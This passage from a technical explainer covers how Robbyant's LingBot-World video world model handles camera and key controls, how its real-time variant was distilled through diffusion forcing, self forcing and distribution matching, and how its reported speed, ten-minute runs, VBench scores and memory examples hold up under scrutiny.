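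The shift also changes how much work each expert does when the model generates a clip. The table assumes evenly spaced steps before the shift and a switch between experts at 0.875.

| Shift s | t = 0.5 becomes | Share of steps for the high-noise expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 42% |
| 12 | 0.92 | 63% |

Wan's users encounter these settings when they generate video. Hugging Face's *Wan*, a guide to Wan2.1, suggests a shift of 3 for 480p and 5 for 720p, with higher values for larger pictures. For Wan2.2, vLLM lists 5 for 720p but 12 for 480p, so practice does not follow the theory closely. Robbyant gives no values for its training. Under the square-root rule, a clip twelve times as long would need a shift about 3.5 times as large, but the rule assumes that every frame is identical, and the frames in a walk through a courtyard differ.

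### Describing the camera to the network

After this training the model could generate a minute of video, but users could not precisely control where the camera went. Robbyant's camera files store each pose as a rotation R and a position o, and the lens as its focal lengths fₓ and f_y and image centre (cₓ, c_y). The network could take these numbers directly, but according to *CamCo* (2024), an earlier system for camera control, this gives imprecise results on difficult paths. A few numbers for the whole frame do not specify how any particular part of the picture should change.

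LingBot-World uses Plücker embeddings, which describe the line of sight through every pixel. *CamPilot* (2026) and *SCoPE* (2026) set out the calculation for a pixel at (u, v):

1. Find its direction relative to the camera, ((u − cₓ)/fₓ, (v − c_y)/f_y, 1), and scale this to length one.
2. Rotate it by R to obtain the direction d in the scene.
3. Compute the moment m = o × d, the cross product of the camera's position and that direction.

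The six numbers in d and m identify the line. The direction d shows which way it points, and the moment m shows where it lies in space. Together they give each frame a map with six values per pixel. *CameraCtrl II* (2025) cites the map's fine-grained information about the camera as an advantage.

Take the pixel at the centre of the picture, with x pointing right, y down and z forward. The camera looks straight ahead, so d = (0, 0, 1). At the origin, o is zero and so is the moment. If the camera moves one unit to the right, o becomes (1, 0, 0), and

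m = (1, 0, 0) × (0, 0, 1) = (0, −1, 0).

The direction d stays the same, but the moment m changes because the camera has moved. If the camera instead turns in place at the origin, d changes and m stays at zero.

Walking forward moves the camera along the central pixel's line of sight, so that pixel's d and m stay the same. For a pixel further to the right, with d = (0.71, 0, 0.71), the moment m changes from zero to (0, 0.71, 0). The network can therefore recognise forward movement only from pixels away from the centre, which is a good reason to supply the whole map.

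The map also has to fit the smaller grid of the latent frames. *DualCamCtrl* (2025) uses a camera encoder made for Wan2.1 that folds each block of 8 by 8 pixels into one cell, turning six values per pixel into 384 per cell. The paper also identifies a weakness of Plücker embeddings. An earlier model, given the same camera path in different scenes, moved the camera differently in each. The embedding contains no information about the size of the scene, and moving one unit to the right means something different on a tabletop than in a mountain valley.

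### Adding keys and freezing the rest

Robbyant encodes key presses as a multi-hot vector, a list with a 1 for each key that is pressed and a 0 for each key that isn't. If the order is W, A, S, D, walking forward while stepping left gives (1, 1, 0, 0). The software joins this list to the camera map as extra channels. *Advancing Open-source World Models* uses Plücker embeddings for camera rotation and key presses for discrete actions, so that the model can handle both smooth turns and sudden changes.

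The released models separate the two more than this description suggests. *WorldRoamBench* (2026), an outside benchmark, had to convert movement commands into camera paths to test Fast, because Fast takes camera poses. Robbyant's sample command for Base (Act) accepts keys, but it points to the Base (Cam) folder and turns on an option called "allow_act2cam". The option's name suggests that this script, too, turns keys into camera movements.

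The combined signal enters each block of the network through adaptive layer normalisation. Attention first relates the frames to one another. The block then rescales each token's features h to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and small trained layers use the controls to compute a scale γ and a shift β. In its usual form, the operation is

h′ = (1 + γ) · (h − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the features. If a normalised feature is 0.8, a scale of 0.5 and a shift of −0.2 turn it into 1.0. If both are zero, it stays at 0.8. The text description enters afterwards, through a separate attention layer. This way of adding controls costs little, because the number of tokens stays the same.

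Robbyant froze the main network while training these control layers, so the parameters that generate the pictures could not change. Robbyant says this keeps the ability to generate video separate from the ability to follow controls. It says freezing also protects picture quality, because good footage with recorded actions is scarce and much of it is synthetic. If the whole network were trained on such footage, it might follow the keys well but start to make real streets look like a game.

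Because the original network is frozen, the new layers can only steer what it can already generate. That may be one reason why LingBot-World's controls are mostly limited to walking and looking around, even though its training data included recordings of doors, objects and fights. The number of those recordings could matter as much, and Robbyant has not published a comparison with a model in which every layer was trained.

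### What Robbyant did not disclose

*Advancing Open-source World Models* does not give the amount of training video, in clips or hours, or the share that came from each of the three sources. It also omits the names of the games, the number and type of processors, the length of the training, and the clip lengths used between five and 60 seconds. Skywork, by comparison, had published the number of clips it made for Matrix-Game 2.0.

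These omissions make the method hard to judge as well as to copy. Robbyant credits the loops, the captions, the longer clips and the noisier steps with improving the model, but it never removes one of them to measure its effect. LingBot-World-Base uses nearly three times as many parameters as Yume-1.5 at each denoising step. If it generates better video, part of the reason could be that it is a larger network trained on more footage.

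## How the model was made fast enough to play

Players cannot steer LingBot-World-Base live because its bidirectional attention covers the whole clip, so the model needs every control input in advance. It also takes many denoising steps; Robbyant's sample command for Base (Act) uses 20.

LingBot-World-Fast generates one short chunk at a time with a single network of 14 billion parameters. It normally takes four steps per chunk, according to the documentation of SGLang, open-source software that can run the model as a live service. Robbyant derived Fast from Base by switching to causal attention and then using distillation to cut the number of steps and reduce drift.

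### One minute of video in tokens

LingBot-World inherits its encoder from Wan. According to Alibaba's technical report on Wan, the encoder compresses video by a factor of eight in height and width and by four in time, and stores 16 numbers for each cell of the resulting grid. The network then groups the cells into patches of two by two, each of which becomes one token. For a 480p picture of 480 by 832 pixels, the sums are:

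- cells per latent frame: 480/8 × 832/8 = 60 × 104
- tokens per latent frame: 30 × 52 = 1,560
- latent frames in a minute: 1 + 960/4 = 241
- tokens in a minute: 241 × 1,560 = 375,960

The Wan2.2 family also has an encoder that compresses more and would produce fewer tokens, but Wan-AI lists it only for the five-billion-parameter model. *Cache-Aware Conv3D Lowering Across Embedded World-Model Decoders* (2026), a study of decoder speed, uses LingBot inputs with 16 channels and 60 by 104 cells, which fits the weaker compression.

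With bidirectional attention, each attention layer has to relate about 141 billion pairs of tokens at every denoising step. Alibaba's report expresses the cost of one pass as

L(αsh² + βs²h),

where L is the number of layers, s the number of tokens and h the number of values that describe each token. The constants α and β stand for the linear layers, which process tokens separately, and for attention. Doubling the length of a clip doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

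### Attention restricted to the past

Robbyant chose block causal attention, which still lets tokens attend to later frames in their own chunk. If each chunk has three latent frames and frames are numbered from zero, frame 4 can use frames 0 to 5 but not frame 6.

Robbyant kept free attention within each chunk, rather than limiting each frame to earlier ones, because it helps keep neighbouring frames consistent. Longer chunks would extend this benefit, but they would make the player wait longer for a key press to take effect, since SGLang applies new controls only between chunks.

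*Advancing Open-source World Models* does not give the length of Fast's chunks. Three latent frames is a reasonable guess, because SGLang's example program requests nine frames per chunk, and three latent frames produce nine frames at the start of a video. Matrix-Game 2.0 also uses three latent frames per chunk.

The new attention pattern by itself saves only about half the work. A minute of video has about 80 chunks of three latent frames. Each chunk attends only to itself and the chunks before it, so the total is 1 + 2 + … + 80 = 3,240 pairs of chunks, compared with 80 × 80 = 6,400 for bidirectional attention.

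The KV cache makes a larger difference. Causal attention makes the cache possible because later chunks can never change earlier ones. Without the cache, the software would have to reprocess the whole past for every new chunk, which over 80 chunks would take about 27 times as much attention computation.

The cache takes up a lot of memory, however. *Quant VideoGen* (2026) gives the example of LongCat-Video, a generator from the Chinese company Meituan. Its cache for five seconds of 480p video, or roughly 38,000 tokens, takes up about 34 gigabytes, compared with 27 for the model's parameters. At the same rate per token, a minute of LingBot-World's video would need a cache of about 340 gigabytes.

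Software for running Fast therefore offers ways to shrink the cache. SGLang can compress older chunks to four bits per number, with some loss of precision, while leaving the current chunk and the latest completed one uncompressed. NVIDIA provides one version of Fast with a full cache and another with a window of 15 and a "sink" of 3. If these numbers count latent frames, as their names suggest, the second version keeps the latest 3.75 seconds of video and permanently retains about the first half-second.

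The table gives the estimated number of token pairs each attention layer processes for a minute of 480p video. The Base estimate assumes 20 passes. The Fast estimate assumes chunks of three latent frames, each needing four denoising passes and one more to fill the cache. It also assumes that the 18-frame cache includes the new chunk.

| Model | Passes | Pairs of tokens per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 20 | 2.8 trillion |
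| Fast, full cache | 5 | 355 billion |
| Fast, cache of 18 latent frames | 5 | 53 billion |

Speed improves less than these numbers suggest, because the linear layers' work falls only in proportion to the number of passes, which drops from 20 to five. A short cache also weakens the model's memory of places the player revisits, although NVIDIA's version keeps the opening frames. Robbyant limited the cache's length when it trained Fast but does not give the limit.

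The decoder needed no such redesign because Wan's was already causal and Alibaba had given it a small cache of its own. Its filters span three successive frames, so it keeps the features of the last two and can decode a new latent frame as soon as it arrives. The encoder and decoder together have only 127 million parameters. NVIDIA's version with the shorter cache replaces the decoder with TAEHV to save more time.

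### Starting from the high-noise expert

Robbyant wanted Fast to be a single network, instead of two experts like Base, to keep training and live use simple. It started from Base's high-noise expert because that expert modelled movement better. Robbyant says that in its experiments, models started from the high-noise expert followed the controls better than those started from the low-noise one, but it publishes no figures.

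Robbyant had also trained the expert on progressively longer clips, from five seconds to a minute, so it could already handle sequences of different lengths. Robbyant says this made the change to causal attention more stable.

However, the high-noise expert had trained only on very noisy video. During play, the network has to process each finished chunk, which has no added noise, to produce the keys and values for the cache. The expert might encode these clean frames badly, and every later chunk would then depend on that encoding. Robbyant therefore added examples with zero noise to the training.

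The rest of this stage used a method from *Diffusion Forcing*, a 2024 NeurIPS paper by Chen, Martí Monsó and colleagues. Ordinary video diffusion adds the same amount of noise to every frame of a training clip, while diffusion forcing chooses the amount separately for each part of the sequence. In one training example, chunk 1 might be clean, chunk 2 almost pure noise and chunk 3 somewhere in between. Chen and colleagues regard noise as a partial mask, with a clean frame fully visible and a frame of pure noise fully covered. The network learns to restore any chunk from earlier chunks that may themselves be noisy to varying degrees.

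The older alternative is teacher forcing, in which the network always receives clean, real past frames. According to Chen and colleagues, models trained this way tend to break down when they generate video longer than their training clips. Diffusion forcing instead trains the network on imperfect past frames. During generation, their method also labels finished frames as slightly noisy, so that the network relies less on their exact details. With this labeling, their model generated video well beyond its training length, while the models they compared it with diverged. Their model was a simple recurrent network, far smaller than LingBot-World, so the result shows that the idea works but gives little indication of how much it helps at 14 billion parameters.

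Robbyant's training loss at this stage is

E‖G(xₜⁱ, t, a) − x₀ⁱ‖².

G is the network, xₜⁱ is a piece of video at noise level t, x₀ⁱ is the clean original, and a stands for the controls. The loss is the squared difference between the network's output and the clean original. Robbyant trained at only a few noise levels, chosen to match the steps the finished model would take, because training at a thousand levels does little for a model that generates in four steps.

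Other developers have chosen differently. *WorldLine* (2026), a paper on a world model for robot arms, uses teacher forcing to introduce causal attention. It then trains a four-step student to reproduce points along the teacher's denoising path before matching distributions. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) calls teacher forcing the standard training stage in current systems and says that diffusion forcing only partly closes the gap between training and use.

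### Training on generated histories

At this point Fast could generate plausible video in response to controls, but Robbyant found that it drifted significantly once a run exceeded the training length. Diffusion forcing trains the network on past frames from real footage with random noise added. Training on random noise does not prepare it for the faults in generated video, such as a wall turning slightly yellow or a lamp post leaning.

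Robbyant's remedy was to train the student on histories it had generated itself, as Skywork had done for Matrix-Game 2.0. The method comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self Forcing*. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) writes the procedure as two alternating operations, given here with a for the controls in place of the text description:

x̂ᵢ = G(zᵢ; sg(C<ᵢ), a)

Cᵢ = G_KV(x̂ᵢ; sg(C<ᵢ), a)

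In the first line, the network turns noise zᵢ into chunk x̂ᵢ, using the cache C<ᵢ of all earlier chunks. The second line is the extra pass that adds the finished chunk to the cache. If the wall in chunk 5 comes out too yellow, chunk 6 has to continue from that wall, and training can teach the network to stop the colour from getting worse.

The symbol sg means "stop gradient". The training software uses gradients to work out how to change each parameter to reduce the loss, and computing them requires the intermediate results of every operation. A one-minute run involves about 400 passes through the network, so storing the intermediate results from all of them would take far too much memory. Robbyant therefore computes gradients only through the most recent K generation steps, although the network still uses the whole available history to generate the video. Robbyant does not say how large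 K is.

This shortcut limits what the model can learn. Suppose a lamp post starts to lean in chunk 10 and has become a tree by chunk 30. The loss on chunk 30 can train the network to handle a leaning post better, but if chunk 10 lies outside the last K steps, the gradient cannot reach the computation that made the post lean. The student therefore learns more about recovering from old faults than about which small faults will grow. *Connected Self Forcing* is a later attempt to overcome this limit.

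Huang and colleagues report that their method generated video in real time on one processor, with a delay of less than a second, and matched or exceeded the quality of much slower bidirectional models. But drift also has other causes. According to *Trajectory Forcing*, researchers have seen colour shifts and blurring even in models trained on their own output. Robbyant changed an earlier part of the process for its next version, and in *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026) it credits causal pretraining for stable quality over unlimited runs.

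### Matching the teacher's distribution

In ordinary training, the target for chunk 12 is chunk 12 of the real clip. This target is unreliable when the student trains on video it has generated itself. After eleven generated chunks, a passer-by may be on the other side of the street, so the real chunk 12 no longer continues the scene. Measuring the squared difference from the real chunk would then penalise a good continuation.

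The loss needs to measure whether the video as a whole is plausible, given the controls. Robbyant used distribution matching distillation (DMD), a method that Yin, Gharbi and colleagues developed for still pictures in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (2023). Their student model took 90 milliseconds to generate a picture, against 2,590 for its teacher, the image generator Stable Diffusion. The student's pictures, taken together, had to be distributed like the teacher's, but it did not have to turn a given piece of noise into the same picture as the teacher.

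In their terms, p_real is the distribution the student should match and p_fake is the distribution of its current output. DMD reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D = E[log p_fake(x) − log p_real(x)], where x = G(z).

The average is over samples x that the student generates from noise z. D is zero if the two distributions are the same, and large if the student often produces something that is rare in p_real.

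Nobody can compute these probabilities for a video, but training needs only the gradient of D. Changing the student's parameters θ affects D in two ways, by moving the samples and by changing the function p_fake. The second effect averages to zero, because total probability always stays at one. This leaves

∇D = E[(s_fake(x) − s_real(x)) · ∂x/∂θ],

where s(x) is the score, the gradient of log p(x) with respect to x. A score points in the direction in which samples become more probable. Training moves against the gradient of D, so it pushes each sample along s_real − s_fake, towards what is typical of the target and away from what is typical only of the student.

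For example, suppose the student generates single numbers instead of videos. The target is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and the student produces N(2,1) by adding 2 to random noise. The score of a normal distribution with variance 1 is its mean minus x, so s_real = −x and s_fake = 2 − x.

| Sample x | s_real | s_fake | s_real − s_fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
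| 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | −5 | −3 | −2 |

The difference is −2 everywhere, so every sample moves down by the same amount. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's mean falls from 2 to 1.8. The difference is then −1.8, and the next update brings the mean to 1.62. After 20 updates, the mean is about 0.24. The updates shrink as the distributions approach each other and reach zero when they match.

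Both scores are necessary. With s_real alone, a sample at 5 would move down and a sample at −1 would move up until all of them sat at 0, the most probable value. The student's output would have the right mean but no variety. Subtracting s_fake counteracts this by pushing samples away from values the student already produces too often.

The fake score also has to change as the student changes. If it stayed at 2 − x while the student's mean fell, the push would remain −2, and the mean would reach 0 after ten updates and then become negative. Robbyant therefore updates the fake-score network several times for each update of the student, a rule it took from a 2024 follow-up to DMD.

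#### Estimating the scores of a video

For video, diffusion models supply the scores. If xₜ = αₜx + σₜε is a noisy version of a sample and μ(xₜ) is a network's estimate of the clean original, then

s(xₜ) = −(xₜ − αₜμ(xₜ))/σₜ².

Subtracting the fake score from the real one cancels xₜ and leaves αₜ(μ_real − μ_fake)/σₜ². The training software adds noise to a video from the student and passes the noisy video through two denoising networks. If the student's trees are blurred, the network that represents the target restores sharp leaves, while the network trained on the student's output produces blurred ones. The difference between the two results shows how the trees should change.

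The added noise also helps early in training, when a student's video may look like nothing in the target distribution and the score there is undefined or unreliable. Noise spreads both distributions out until they overlap. In the example with single numbers, a blend of 0.6x and 0.8ε turns the target into N(0,1) and the student's output into N(1.2,1). The scores now differ by −1.2, a weaker push in the same direction.

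In LingBot-World, the frozen Base model supplies the real score. The fake-score network starts as a copy of Base, including both experts, and learns from the student's videos. These two networks and the student have about 70 billion parameters in total, of which Fast keeps 14 billion.

Base can still use bidirectional attention here because the student finishes the video before Base processes it. Late frames can therefore affect how Base assesses early ones, so a gradual change in a street's colour counts as a fault of the whole video. Both score networks also receive the controls. If the player holds W and the student's camera stands still, Base's version tends to move forward, and the difference pushes the student to move its camera forward too.

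The original DMD student generated a picture in one step. *Data-free Multistep Diffusion Distillation* (2026) credits the 2024 sequel with extending the method to several steps with a single shared network, and LingBot-World-Fast follows this pattern. Distillation can also save passes within each step. Diffusion models often use classifier-free guidance, which means running twice at each step, with and without the text description, and exaggerating the difference so that the picture follows the text more closely. According to SGLang, live LingBot sessions commonly set the guidance strength to 1, which removes the exaggeration, so the model needs only one pass.

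DMD can produce a student that misses some of the kinds of output it should learn. When Yin, Gharbi and colleagues tested it on a target distribution with two separate peaks, the student learned the nearer peak and missed the other entirely. They fixed this by adding a loss that compared the student's pictures with pictures the teacher had made from the same noise. Robbyant does not mention such a loss in its description of its training. A student with this fault might generate good streets but too few kinds of street. Robbyant says its sample videos show no significant collapse of this sort, though it did not measure variety.

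### Why Robbyant added a discriminator

After distribution matching, Fast's videos were often still worse than Base's. *Advancing Open-source World Models* gives several possible reasons. The student started from the high-noise expert, so it lacked the low-noise expert's ability to produce fine detail. It also used causal attention and only a few denoising steps.

Robbyant considers another reason more important, which is that the student learns Base's mistakes along with its strengths. This happens because the "real" score, despite its name, comes from Base and not from real video. In the example with single numbers, suppose real data have a mean of 0 but the teacher has learned 0.3. DMD moves the student to 0.3 and stops there, because the two scores then agree.

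Robbyant therefore added a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell real videos from generated ones, while the student learns to make videos that the discriminator classifies as real. This is the method used in a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In the example, the discriminator would learn that values below 0.3 are more common in the real data than in the student's output, and would push the student's values lower. With both losses, the student's mean would settle between 0 and 0.3, depending on the weight of each. Robbyant does not give the weights it used.

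The discriminator is a small addition to the fake-score network, which already computes detailed features of the student's videos. The adversarial loss changes only this addition, and the rest of the network continues to learn from the ordinary diffusion loss. Training the whole network to pick out generated videos could make its estimate of the student's distribution less reliable, and the main training signal depends on that estimate.

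GANs are often unstable in training, so developers commonly add penalties on the discriminator to stabilize them. Robbyant left these penalties out because it found DMD stable enough. It says the discriminator substantially improved picture quality while the model still followed the controls and stayed consistent over long runs. It has not published scores for a version of Fast trained without the discriminator.

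## What the team's own tests showed about speed, length and quality

The finished LingBot-World-Fast generates 16 frames of 480p video per second on "one GPU node", with a latency of under one second, according to *Advancing Open-source World Models*. A node is a single server, which in a data centre usually holds eight GPUs. Robbyant doesn't say how many GPUs its node had or what type they were. The sample commands published with its code use eight GPUs for both Base and Fast, which suggests that the test did too.

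The speed applies only to Fast, the distilled model. *WBench* (2026), an outside benchmark, ran LingBot-World at 1280 by 704 pixels on one A100, and generation took 268.8 times as long as the video lasted, or about nine minutes for two seconds of video at 16 frames per second. The slow result suggests that *WBench* tested Base, which uses many denoising steps. Yume-1.5 took only 1.7 times the video's length at the same picture size on the same kind of processor.

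### Sixteen frames per second

*WorldRoamBench* reports that on much smaller hardware, a single H20, Fast averaged 1.79 frames per second at 480p over 20 runs. The H20 is a less powerful processor that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Robbyant's figure of 16 frames per second is about nine times as high. At the H20's speed, a minute of video takes almost nine minutes to generate.

The choice of processor explains part of the gap. On the H20, none of the ten open models in the benchmark generated frames as fast as its own playback rate. Matrix-Game 2.0, which Skywork had run at 25 frames per second on one H100, reached 6.26 on the H20. HY-World 1.5 reached 1.30, although it has only eight billion parameters.

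Using several processors could close most of the gap. If eight H20s shared the work perfectly, they would generate 8 × 1.79 = 14.3 frames per second, a little short of 16. In practice they would be slower, because they have to exchange data at every attention layer.

Faster processors and better software also increase speed. NVIDIA's *Models*, a list of timings for the chipmaker's FlashDreams software, compares three programs (Robbyant's own code, the open-source LightX2V, and FlashDreams) running Fast on four processors. NVIDIA gives the time per chunk, which the table converts to frames per second using the 12-frame chunk that *WorldRoamBench* lists for the model. The GB200 and GB300 are newer than the H100.

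| Four processors | Robbyant's code | LightX2V | FlashDreams |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,950 ms (6.2 fps) | 740 ms (16.2 fps) | 629 ms (19.1 fps) |
| GB200 | 1,113 ms (10.8 fps) | 717 ms (16.7 fps) | 449 ms (26.7 fps) |
| GB300 | 1,032 ms (11.6 fps) | 602 ms (19.9 fps) | 394 ms (30.5 fps) |

Robbyant's code runs at about six frames per second on four H100s, and eight would give at most 12. The other two programs exceed 16 on the same four processors. Robbyant's figure is therefore credible for one powerful server with well-tuned software, but the scripts released in April may not reach it.

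NVIDIA has an interest in FlashDreams doing well, and the test conditions may have slowed Robbyant's code, because all three programs had to use the same attention routine and Robbyant's instructions install a different one. The speeds in the table are also somewhat overstated for all three programs. According to NVIDIA's instructions for running Robbyant's model, the charted time covers the four denoising steps of the sixth chunk, about four seconds into a video. Decoding adds to that time, and later chunks take longer if the cache keeps the whole past.

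Robbyant published no speed for 720p, although its comparison table lists 720p and real-time play together. Fast accepts both 480p and 720p, according to Robbyant's model card. A 720p latent frame has 45 × 80 = 3,600 tokens, 2.3 times as many as at 480p, so the linear layers do 2.3 times as much computation and attention does 5.3 times as much. A server that just reaches 16 frames per second at 480p would run at about three to seven frames per second at 720p.

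### From a key press to the screen

Frame rate differs from response time because the software applies new controls only between chunks of frames. At 16 frames per second, a 12-frame chunk lasts 0.75 seconds.

A server that takes 0.75 seconds to generate each chunk is just fast enough for continuous play. It reads the keys, generates the chunk and then starts to show it. If the player presses a key just before the server reads the keys, the picture begins to respond 0.75 seconds later, but a press just afterwards takes 1.5 seconds because the server doesn't read it until it starts the next chunk. The average is a little over 1.1 seconds, not counting any delay from decoding or the network.

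Robbyant does not define its "latency of under 1 second". The time needed to generate one chunk fits that description, but the delay a player experiences may not, because it can be up to 0.75 seconds longer. With NVIDIA's best generation time of 0.394 seconds, the delay would be between about 0.4 and 1.1 seconds. On the single H20, the player would wait at least the 6.7 seconds it takes to generate a chunk.

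A delay of about a second is tolerable for strolling through a temple, but users would find it hard to stop at the edge of a cliff. Feedback would also arrive too late for a robot-control program that corrects its movements many times a second.

### Ten minutes of video

*Advancing Open-source World Models* states that the model can run for up to ten minutes "without significant degradation". At 16 frames per second, that is 9,600 frames, or 800 chunks, and ten times the length of Robbyant's longest training clips. The paper's evidence is a figure with frames sampled from a long video. On its project website, Robbyant drops the qualification and promises very long video "without degrading".

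Robbyant attributes this video to "our model" without naming the variant, and it does not say that anyone steered it live. Either variant could have produced it. Base learned to continue existing footage, so Robbyant could have extended a clip section by section. At the speed reported in *WBench*, Base would need about 45 hours on one A100 to generate ten minutes of video. Fast could have generated that much in ten minutes.

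Fast could hardly have kept all ten minutes in its cache, however. If it used as much memory per token as LongCat-Video, the cache would take up about 3.4 terabytes, and NVIDIA warns that long runs of Fast may exhaust the memory of a single processor. With a shorter cache, the picture could stay sharp for ten minutes even if most of the earlier video was no longer stored. The ten-minute claim is therefore about drift and provides little evidence that the model can recall earlier scenes.

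Sampled frames are limited evidence even of drift. They can show that the last picture is still sharp and coherent, but they miss flicker, sudden jumps between samples, and objects that appear only briefly. If the camera keeps moving into new territory, a viewer also can't tell whether it has left a village and reached a forest or the village has turned into one. Mao and colleagues scored the end of their 30-second runs separately, but Robbyant did not score its opening and closing seconds that way. It also doesn't say how many ten-minute runs it tried.

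Robbyant lists the coherent length as a limitation, calling it "insufficient for extended gameplay". This is consistent with the ten-minute video if that run was unusually good. The abstract describes only a "minute-level horizon", which is probably a better guide to ordinary use. The first hour-long run came with version 2.0 in July.

### The VBench scores

Robbyant's only numerical test of quality used VBench. *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) divided the quality of generated video into separate measures and checked the automatic scores against people's preferences. Robbyant chose it because tests designed for world models were still at an early stage. The team scored 100 videos, each over 30 seconds long, and compared LingBot-World with Yume-1.5 and HY-World 1.5. Higher is better in every row.

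| Measure | What it assesses | Yume-1.5 | HY-World 1.5 | LingBot-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging quality | sharpness and freedom from noise | 0.5838 | 0.6512 | 0.6683 |
| Aesthetic quality | visual appeal | 0.5185 | 0.5487 | 0.5660 |
| Dynamic degree | share of videos with marked movement | 0.7612 | 0.7217 | 0.8857 |
| Motion smoothness | how predictable frames are from their neighbours | 0.9709 | 0.9897 | 0.9895 |
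| Temporal flickering | steadiness from frame to frame | 0.9545 | 0.9773 | 0.9648 |
| Overall consistency | match between video and description | 0.1994 | 0.2016 | 0.2178 |

LingBot-World has the best score on four measures and HY-World 1.5 on two. The two models are effectively tied on motion smoothness, where their scores differ by only 0.0002. HY-World 1.5 leads by 0.0125 on flickering, and LingBot-World leads by 0.0171 on imaging quality. These gaps are similar in size, though the scales differ, but Robbyant describes LingBot-World as "competitive" on flickering and "superior" on imaging quality. Robbyant gives no margin of error for any score.

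The lead in dynamic degree is much larger, and Robbyant calls this measure crucial for an interactive world model. *Autoregressive View Model* (2026) explains how VBench computes it. Software estimates optical flow, which is how far each part of the picture shifts between neighbouring frames. VBench averages the largest 5% of these shifts to classify each video as static or dynamic. The score is the proportion of videos classified as dynamic, so it doesn't measure how complex the movement was.

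Robbyant nevertheless interprets its score as evidence of "more complex motion in response to user controls", although the calculation does not use the controls. The model could score a perfect 1 even if a player held W in all 100 videos and the camera moved backwards every time. If the player released every key in a room where nothing else moved and the camera correctly stood still, VBench would count the video as static, and the score would fall. A wall that bends as the camera passes can also raise the flow.

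*Enhancing Autoregressive Video Generation via Representation Adversarial Distillation* (2026) similarly warns that the measure detects movement whether or not it is plausible. WorldScore, another set of tests, comes closer to measuring the right movement. It compares the flow in the part of the picture that should move with the flow elsewhere, which discounts the camera's own motion. To test whether the video follows the user's controls, it would also be necessary to recover the camera's path from the generated video and compare it with the keys pressed.

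"Overall consistency" also has a misleading name. It measures how well a video matches its text prompt, so a courtyard that changes shape can still score well if it remains recognisable as the one described. Two other VBench measures are closer to what a player would call consistency. Subject consistency tracks whether the main object keeps its appearance, and background consistency does the same for the setting. Robbyant published neither score and does not explain why, though one reason might be that both measures can favour videos with little motion.

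A share of 100 videos should be a whole number of hundredths, but 0.8857 is not. Robbyant may have used VBench-Long, the version for longer videos. *Connected Self Forcing* used it by cutting each video into two-second clips, scoring the clips and averaging the results. If Robbyant did the same, its test would have been weak at detecting drift, because a street that turns from grey to orange over 30 seconds hardly changes within any two-second clip. In that procedure, only subject and background consistency compare one clip with another.

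Robbyant's sample of 100 videos was small compared with VBench's usual test for short videos, which uses 4,720, five for each of 944 prompts. Robbyant calls its set "curated" but does not explain how it selected the videos or which pictures and controls the three models received.

The paper also does not name the variant of LingBot-World used in the test. If it was Base, the table compares a slow, high-quality model with HY-World 1.5, which Tencent built for live play. Base is also a larger network than either rival. The scores are reasonable evidence that LingBot-World could make somewhat better-looking video than those two models, but not that players would get that quality in real time.

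Robbyant gives no score comparing Fast with Base. It shows sample frames from both and calls the loss of quality in Fast "perceptually marginal". On its website, it acknowledges that real-time play slightly reduces visual fidelity.

### Memory of places out of sight

Robbyant shows five examples of what it calls emergent memory, which the model acquired in training. In three of them the camera leaves a landmark and later returns. Statues and the stones of Stonehenge keep their structure after up to 60 seconds out of view, which is about as long as the memory Google DeepMind claimed for Genie 3.

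The other two examples involve change. In one, the camera moves forward while facing away from a distant bridge, and the bridge is closer when the camera turns back. In the other, a car drives out of view and reappears further along the road. Robbyant's website gives another example, a cat that carries on with what it was doing while out of view. Robbyant concludes that the model simulates how the world changes rather than merely memorising pixels.

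Robbyant chose these landmark examples. They show that a model without stored geometry can restore a scene after a minute, which was not obvious beforehand, but they do not show how often it succeeds. Robbyant does not say how many runs it made, and a model that restored the scene in only one run out of ten would still supply five good examples from about 50 attempts. *WorldRoamBench* later measured revisit memory over many runs and gave the model a low score.

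Famous landmarks also make the task easier. Stonehenge appears in countless photographs, so the model could generate a convincing version even if it retained nothing from the earlier frames. The text prompt can help too, because it still applies while the camera points elsewhere. A prompt that mentions a statue on a pedestal makes the model more likely to generate one again when the camera returns. An arbitrary detail, such as the order of coloured jars on a shelf, would be a harder test.

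The car example has a similar problem. A car looks plausible at many points on a road, so its reappearance does not show that the model kept track of it. A better test would repeat the scene with the camera turned away for two, four and eight seconds. A car travelling at ten metres per second should reappear about 20, 40 and 80 metres further on. If it didn't, that would suggest the model places a car wherever one looks natural.

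### Events, an exploring agent and 3D scenes

*Advancing Open-source World Models* also demonstrates possible uses, such as "promptable world events", in which a user changes the text description during generation. This lets the model produce several different futures from one picture. A ride on a winged creature towards a jungle temple can continue in winter, at night or as pixel art. Other prompts add specific things, such as birds and fish at the Trevi Fountain.

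To change the whole scene, Robbyant combined the model's response to text with a variant of Ditto, an earlier project by several of the same researchers on editing video with written instructions. The demonstration therefore used more than the movement controls described in the training stages. Robbyant suggests that added objects could help test robots and self-driving cars, for instance by checking how they react to an unexpected event. Such tests would require the objects to behave realistically, but the examples show only that they appear and fit the scene.

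The exploring agent is a version of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model from Alibaba. Robbyant trained it further on pictures paired with the actions that followed them. It works in three stages:

1. The agent receives a picture and produces ten seconds of key presses, with W, A, S and D for walking and I, J, K and L for turning the camera.
2. Software converts the keys into a camera path.
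3. LingBot-World generates video along that path.

According to Robbyant's description, this agent learned from the same recordings as LingBot-World, and the simulator only displayed the result, although Robbyant introduces it as an agent that uses the simulator to learn how to explore. The agent did not practise inside a generated world, receive a reward or improve through trial and error. Robbyant set it no task and reports no success rate. The example shows that software can operate the controls, which is necessary for training robots in generated scenes but far from sufficient.

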